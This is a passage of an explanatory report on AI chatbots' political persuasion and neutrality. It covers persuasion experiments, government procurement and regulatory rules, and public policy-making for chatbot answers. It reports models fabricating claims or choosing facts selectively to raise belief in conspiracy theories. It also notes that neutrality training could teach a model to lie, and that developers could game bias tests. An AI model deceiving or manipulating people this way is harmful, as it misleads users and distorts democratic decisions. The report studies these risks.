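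| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

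On average, the models were not clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but people who heard arguments against a theory were more likely to change their minds completely. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to mislead.

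The researchers had explicitly allowed most of the models to invent evidence, so these figures describe what the models can do, and ordinary users should encounter these effects much less often. Telling the models to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds and hardly changed the helpful one. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model, limited to real facts, ended up arguing against the theory.

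Some of the effect remained even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can raise belief with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A company would miss this problem if it checked only whether each sentence is true or how well citations support an answer.

Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whom the unsafeguarded model had argued into a theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. The first group also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative, so thumbs-up ratings would have favoured the misleading conversations. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

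Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a similar danger on ordinary political issues. Their experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

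The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One likely reason is that a model that has to make more claims runs out of good ones. Accuracy doesn't necessarily weaken an argument, since instructing a model to be accurate barely affected its case against conspiracy theories. But the loss of accuracy means a company shouldn't train a model to maximise changes in belief, even for a good cause. The newest models in this study date from early 2025. Later ones may be more accurate, but this training would still reward persuasion rather than accuracy.

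Conversations in this study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, a larger difference than in *Just the Facts*. Everyone in this study received the same message, whereas the message in *Just the Facts* answered each person's own reasons. About 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Users rarely talk to a model that has been instructed to persuade them, so a study of more ordinary conversations is in some ways more relevant. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered US voters when Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected candidates for 2024. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Nobody told the models to favour either candidate, but the Democratic lead in the sample grew from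 0.7% to 4.6%. Nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him and 24% of neutral participants moved towards Biden, while Biden's supporters hardly changed.

This is good evidence that a model can influence voters without being instructed to, but weaker evidence about current chatbots. According to Stray, the models were instructed to include their "own subjective thoughts", which the companies' policies now discourage on partisan questions. The Princeton audit of real accounts in 2026 found that ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. Potter and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, and point out that such effects often fade and tend to be smaller close to an election. They couldn't determine whether the shift came from slanted wording, facts that voters hadn't known, or something else.

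*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) looked at policy issues instead of candidates. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. That is at least as much as professional campaign advertising achieves. The models differed from either party on some topics, so this influence could move the same reader left on one issue and right on another.

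### What a reputation for bias does

A chatbot that seems partisan may lose some of its ability to correct factual errors. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits reduce a country's wealth. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to be truthful and argue for the economists' view. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

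Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of participants who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it. Participants who read the warning wrote more and argued more, and afterwards they were slightly less inclined to trust AI chatbots in general. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

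The model gave its arguments under the same instructions in every group, so the correction shrank because of what people believed about the model. Even after the strongest warning, most of the correction remained. A company can't fully control what people believe about its model, because politicians will accuse chatbots of bias whatever the chatbots say. Real slant on value questions makes those accusations easier to believe, which then weakens the model's corrections on the factual questions where it could help most.

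A less partisan warning may do less damage. In *Just the Facts*, telling people the model would try to change their minds had no clear effect on the result. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation gave people some protection from a model trying to shift their views. A warning that helps people resist propaganda may also make some of them resist a correct answer, so researchers should test such warnings with both.

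More neutral wording can increase readers' trust, but only if it changes more than individual words. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that replacing emotive words with milder ones had no detectable effect on how conservative readers saw an article. Reframing the whole story slightly increased trust, even among liberals, whose side the original had favoured. The study also tested simulated readers in place of human ones, but their responses greatly overstated how much the changes would reduce perceived bias.

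### The trial that is missing

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to get a one-sided, consensus or multi-perspective answer to the same question and then measured all three outcomes. The closest is probably *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), in which 83 people used a chatbot during online discussions. One version was balanced, one opposed the user's view and one reinforced it. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced version, 5.17 for the reinforcing one and 4.56 for the opposing one.

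In the trial, balanced answers didn't reduce trust in the chatbot. But 63% of people in the balanced group described its answers as friendly and informative support for views they already held, so they may not have taken in the opposing views. The trial had no consensus answer, and the trust ratings don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

A better trial would use at least one settled question and one open one. For the settled question, researchers could measure whether readers end up with the right answer. An open question has no right answer, so they could ask readers to explain the view they reject and have people who hold that view judge the explanation. The trial would also need roughly 1,570 people for each kind of answer to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, which is about the size of the effect that consensus messages have on belief. With 28 per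 group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or more.

### Is changing someone's mind a breach of neutrality?

One view is that a neutral chatbot should leave its users' political opinions unchanged, because people who ask for information have not agreed to let anyone change their vote. A newspaper that shifts its readers' opinions competes with other newspapers, but a large share of the public now uses models from a few companies, so a small push in one direction could decide a close election. Aldahoul and Ibrahim warn that models controlled by companies or governments could become a powerful tool of political influence.

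Stray's objection, that such a chatbot would have to hide persuasive facts, follows from how a company would train it. The company could repeat the *Hidden Persuaders* experiment many times and adjust the model whenever voters' intentions moved. The model would eventually have no average effect on votes, but it would have learned to stop people from changing their minds, even by lying or by arguing against users who had doubts. AI safety researchers noticed the same problem with robots in 2016. A robot that loses points for any change in its surroundings has a reason to stop people from changing them too.

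In Stray's view, a chatbot does nothing wrong if it changes someone's mind with a better argument, but it manipulates them if it does so by leaving out an important fact or perspective. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* mostly agrees, and suggests borrowing the idea of "multi-partiality" from peace negotiators, who try to engage fairly with every side without treating all sides as morally equivalent. This allows more judgement than Stray's standard of maximum equal approval. Asked whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, a chatbot that follows Stray's standard would present the arguments on both sides, while a multi-partial one could also say which claims about the killing are well documented.

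Stray has the stronger case, but the standard is difficult to enforce. The conspiracy experiments showed that users can't easily tell a good argument from a careful selection of facts, and their trust in the chatbot doesn't show which one they got. A company can investigate by adding what an answer left out. Suppose an answer about a carbon tax raises support from 45% to 51%. The company then adds the strongest accurate point the answer omitted, such as the cost to people in villages without buses, and shows the new version to a similar group. If support reaches only 46%, most of the original shift depended on the omission. If it still reaches 51%, that omission doesn't explain the shift, and the company can test others.

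This test suits questions of value. On a settled question, the addition would often be a contrarian claim, and readers in Imundo and Rapp's study became less accurate after reading one. For settled questions, the company should check the answer against the evidence and accept that a good answer will change some people's minds.

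## Who sets the rules

A company that checks its chatbot's answers against the evidence also chooses which sources count as evidence and which questions count as settled. It makes these choices for millions of people, most of whom don't know about them. It knows the model best and can rewrite the system prompt overnight, but it has commercial reasons not to offend regulators or large customers. Governments can influence its choices through laws and contracts, auditors can test the results, and members of the public can help write the policy.

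### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

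Under the second principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can therefore comply by disclosing the system prompt, the written policy or the test results. In principle, a company could sell the government a model with a political lean if it was open about it.

The order gives three examples of what Trump wants to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. A third told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec uses almost the same question as an example and requires the opposite answer.

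These examples are fairly easy to judge, but the order's definition of DEI is much broader. It covers the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" and the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

The order applies only to what the government buys, and states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. But companies often sell the same model to agencies and to the public. If a company changes how it trains that model to win a contract, the public version changes too, whereas a system prompt added only for government customers leaves the public version the same.

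### What vendors must show

The White House budget office had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order, and took three weeks longer. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of an LLM for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
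- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- tutorials or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

An agency can ask for more if it plans a riskier use, such as a public chatbot. It can request the system prompts for handling information that is contradictory or open to interpretation, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also request the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts. It should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

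Large AI companies already publish most of the four minimum documents, and a model with almost any slant could come with all of them. Vought set no passing score for bias and chose no standard test. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have since written different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a detailed clause for the department's contractors. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, changed its wording several times. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) shows that the March draft still named diversity, equity and inclusion as dogmas. In August, Will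 (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to a revised draft, whose disputed parts included the "unbiased AI principles." The final clause mostly drops that term, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Document | What it requires | How the government can enforce it |
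|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | End the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers that don't promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint | Require bias tests and yearly checks; withhold payment |
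| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively | Run its own tests; suspend use at any time |

The Energy Department's clause has no exception for false viewpoints. A model that tells users the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism puts the view that it does at a disadvantage, but another part of the clause requires accurate answers. The department doesn't specify which part prevails when they conflict, so a contractor could reasonably worry about violating the clause whether or not its model gives that answer.

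The GSA's clause is less strict for vendors but gives the government more discretion. Officials may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The June draft let them suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with the problem, but the final clause has no such limit. Vendors also have seven days to report any material change that makes a model's answers substantially more biased or less truthful.

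The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The next day, the Pentagon issued its own contract templates, which its offices can adapt to each purchase, though they must follow the White House's directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). As of the end of 2026, a company that sells one model to several agencies may therefore have to satisfy several definitions of neutrality.

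### Arguments over the order

Supporters can argue that a government, like any buyer, may specify what it wants from software it pays for, and that civil servants shouldn't have to use a tool that favours a party. Trump said more bluntly at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025)). The complaint has some basis, since readers from both US parties saw a left-leaning slant in most companies' models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* opposes the administration's approach but accepts that chatbots have leaned liberal, "sometimes deliberately so". The order also lets vendors comply through disclosure, which is less intrusive than a list of approved answers would be.

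The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Brookings objects that the administration defines ideological bias very broadly, and that building conservative values into AI in the name of neutrality would only replace one slant with another.

The breadth matters most where a listed concept involves questions of fact. In a US experiment published in 2004, researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs and assigned the names at random. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names. A chatbot should mention this and later experiments if someone asks whether employers discriminate by race. Whether the pattern amounts to "systemic racism" depends partly on how the term is defined, but the experiments are evidence. The truth-seeking principle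 formally protects an accurate answer, but a vendor may still think it safer to leave out a finding than to irritate a customer who has listed the concept as a dogma.

There is little evidence that this has happened. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had moved noticeably to the right since earlier tests, and only on one quiz. The other quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Quizzes are a poor measure of how chatbots answer ordinary questions, and Brookings ran these tests before agencies had contract terms to enforce.

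The stronger objection is about who decides whether a model's answers are true. The administration that checks models for truthfulness also changed the CDC's page on autism without new evidence that vaccines cause autism. If an agency judged answers against official pages, an accurate model could fail. No agency is known to have done this, but the GSA's clause would not prevent it. A later administration could also use the clause against ideas it considers dogmas.

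### China's rules

China regulates what chatbots may tell the public, regardless of who funds them. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Providers must also take steps to make answers more accurate. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities.

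A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical requirements for these duties. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which the model must refuse at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

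The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't make its model safe by having it refuse everything political. The model has to give acceptable answers to many of these questions. OpenAI also treats refusal as a fault, but its example of a good answer describes the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989, which a Chinese service could not do without breaking the rules.

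The two approaches are closer on science. For services such as medical information, the Chinese standard lists inaccurate content as a risk if it seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. This is similar to Google's clause on medical consensus, but neither defines the mainstream. Researchers and journalists in China, though, have much less freedom to challenge an official account of what the mainstream is.

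### The European Union's approach

EU law doesn't define what counts as a neutral answer. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence elections or how people vote. A general chatbot has no such stated purpose, but people can still use it for voting advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, although many more parties were running.

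The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies' procedures, not the content of answers. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and try to reduce the risks they create for elections, public debate and media pluralism. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties apply to Google's search engine, including its AI Overviews. They apply to a separate chatbot only if the European Commission decides that it belongs to a regulated category.

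In September 2025, a group of German media associations and civil society organisations complained about Google's AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that coordinates the DSA in Germany. They argued that the summaries can spread false information and keep readers away from the news sites they draw on, which would leave less money for independent reporting. Google disputes that AI features have sharply reduced traffic to websites. Publishers have a commercial interest in the complaint, but a loss of reporting would also make chatbots less accurate by leaving them with fewer sources to ground their answers in.

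The German regulator can pass such a complaint on, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on systemic risk against a service this large. The Commission would also have to decide how many errors are too many. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of the claims in AI Overviews lacked support from the cited pages, and the DSA doesn't specify whether that is a breach. This vagueness is useful because the Commission can require Google to measure and reduce errors without ruling on what is true about vaccines or the minimum wage. Some US officials nevertheless call the DSA censorship, because a company facing a large fine may remove more than the law requires.

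### Governments that influence the training text

A government can affect chatbots in other countries without regulating them, by controlling the news that their models learn from. Hannah Waight and colleagues compared models' answers in many languages and found that answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom were more favourable to governments. That comparison can't show the cause, so they also studied China in detail and found news scripted by the Chinese state in widely used training data. When they trained an open model further on such news, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also gave more positive answers when asked in Chinese than in English.

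The developer's country matters too. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and others, had models from several countries describe many political figures in English and Chinese, then had each model rate how positive its own descriptions were. The same model often rated a person differently in the two languages, and ratings from Western and non-Western models differed for figures involved in international conflicts. Because each model rated its own descriptions, the scores are better evidence of relative differences than of which description was fair.

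A company can therefore apply one policy everywhere and still give people different answers. To find these differences, it should ask the same questions in each language and compare the answers with the same evidence. Local experts can explain what a translated word implies or which dispute an outsider has missed. But in a country where criticising the leader is dangerous, local experts may appear to agree because some of them can't speak freely. The company should include experts from outside the country and let all of them answer anonymously.

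### A public policy on vaccine answers

Asking the people who use chatbots what the rules should be can reduce the power of both companies and governments. Konya, Schirch and colleagues tried this with the American public on three subjects, including vaccines (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). The vaccine policy took about two weeks to develop, and recruiting its 1,600 participants cost $9,544.

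First, 300 people read about the issue, wrote down how a chatbot should behave and voted on each other's suggestions. Nobody could read them all, so software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest. The researchers then looked for suggestions that no group strongly disliked. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the shares of each group, such as women or Republicans, who agree with a suggestion, its score is

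*b* = min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ).

This rule scores each suggestion by its support in the group that likes it least. A suggestion with 85% support among Democrats and 45% among Republicans scores 45%, so it ranks below one with 60% and 58%, which scores 58%. Unlike under maximum equal approval, the score does not depend on the gap between the groups.

GPT-4 turned the best-scoring suggestions into draft clauses, and the researchers chose some of them for an initial policy. Experts revised it, another 300 people commented, and a final 1,000 voted. The policy won 78% support overall, with 87% among Democrats, 76% among independents and 72% among Republicans. The table shows some of its clauses.

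| What the chatbot should do | Support |
|---|---|
| Always suggest talking to a medical professional | 94% |
| Show where its information comes from, with links | 92% |
| Avoid laypeople's opinions, drug advertisements and other material without peer review | 89% |
| Answer questions about possible harms objectively, with data from trusted sources | 86% |
| Prefer medical journals where they contradict drug companies | 77% |
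| Rank sources, with medical societies' guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last | 73% |
| Where there is no medical consensus, give a range of evidence without a definitive answer | 64% |

Nearly three-quarters of Republicans and a larger share of Democrats supported the same policy on vaccines, which is impressive. The ranking of sources has also held up well. It puts medical societies first and doesn't mention government agencies, so the CDC's new page would not have changed an answer about autism. Doctors had suggested this order during the work on medical advice, which shows what experts can add to a public process.

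The clause on missing consensus got the least support of any in the vaccine policy, and it leaves out who decides that a consensus is missing, which is the hardest part. The researchers had asked participants what a chatbot should do when there is no medical consensus "and/or" when there are widespread debates. But a widespread debate can exist even when medical experts agree, as they do about vaccines and autism. Some of the participants' suggestions conflicted yet had the same estimated support. For example, referring people to the CDC, stating well-known facts from both sides, and avoiding the topic altogether each had 55%.

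Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle questions on which the public has no consensus. The facilitators also have a lot of influence, because they write the educational material and choose 7 to 15 clauses from the 30 to 40 that GPT-4 typically produces. They found the experts through their own networks. The participants were more often white and less often religious than Americans in general. Nobody tested a chatbot that followed one of the policies, so public support for a policy doesn't show that such a chatbot would give accurate answers.

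### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI, which had supported that project, later compared public preferences with its own rules, the Model Spec. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' rankings about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity.

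That figure may somewhat overstate agreement. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people for reasons other than the written rules. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A consensus answer matters most on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, but following the majority could also do the most harm there.

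OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises the changes. OpenAI clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, party or politician, as long as the content doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them. It did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to specific audiences, but OpenAI feared this would allow individual targeting on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this because it needed more research on safeguards.

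The decision on tailored political content was reasonable, because each participant judged single answers, and a message that seems harmless on its own can be dangerous when a campaign sends a million versions of it. But the decision also shows that the public gave advice and OpenAI had the final say. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it recognises that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate.

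The public can reasonably decide how much a chatbot should volunteer, whether it should link to its sources and how it should treat moral disagreements. A vote can't establish whether a vaccine causes a disease, but the public could approve the procedure for answering such questions, such as which kinds of experts and evidence to consult, before anyone knows which answer it will produce.

### Limits on whoever decides

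Nobody is both fully expert and fully disinterested, so safeguards should make each decision visible and open to challenge. The simplest safeguard is to publish the policy. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* points out that this lets outsiders tell whether the company intended an answer. Suppose a chatbot hedges on climate change. Users can ask for a correction if the policy calls for a plain answer, or argue against the policy if it calls for hedging. But the published text has to be complete. xAI had published Grok's prompt before the "MechaHitler" posts, but blamed the posts mainly on instructions outside that prompt.

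Companies should also keep a public log of changes. The Energy Department's contractors must give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy or neutrality, but only to the government. When a chatbot's answer to a question changes, ordinary users can't tell whether the evidence, the model or the policy has changed. The log would record the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and who approved the change. If a claim moved from "leaning" to "well supported", the log would also list the studies that prompted the change. It could omit security measures, since attackers could use that information.

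Outside audits can show whether a model follows its policy. Brookings wants a shared standard for measuring political bias, because outsiders can't tell whether companies' own tests measure the same thing or how easily developers could game them. A shared standard would make results comparable, but it would also give one definition of neutrality more influence, and companies would train their models to meet it. An auditor could make this harder by keeping some test questions secret and changing them regularly. Auditors may also favor whoever funds them. Under the DSA, companies pay their own auditors, who may want to be hired again, while an auditor that depends on government money may not fairly judge a model that contradicts the government.

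Users need a way to get errors corrected. The budget office accepts an inbox as a feedback mechanism, but having an inbox doesn't oblige anyone to reply. The Energy Department goes further by requiring contractors to sort reports by priority and deal with them. For the public, a company could promise to answer a well-documented complaint within a fixed time, publish its reasons, and allow an appeal to a panel it doesn't control. Reviewers should judge a complaint by its evidence, not by how many people send it. Otherwise, an organised campaign could reopen any settled question.

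The last proposal is to have several competing models instead of one neutral one. Buyl and colleagues see some merit in this, because they doubt that any model can be free of ideology and worry about what a regulator might impose in the name of neutrality. OpenAI has also suggested that future models could have several defaults reflecting different values. Competition limits the damage from a single company's bias and gives users an alternative if a government pressures one provider. It works best for questions of value, because on questions of fact it lets people choose the chatbot that repeats what they already believe.

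A political label is also a poor guide to a chatbot's answers. Of the two conservative chatbots that Brookings tested, Gab's Arya consistently leaned right but changed its answer to 42.5% of 80 questions when asked again. Truth Search, from Trump's company Truth Social, cited a handful of mostly conservative outlets, yet its answers fell on the liberal side of both quizzes. Having a choice of chatbots also doesn't help much when they have learned from the same text. If state media supply most of the Mandarin coverage of a subject, a user who switches chatbots may get the same slant.
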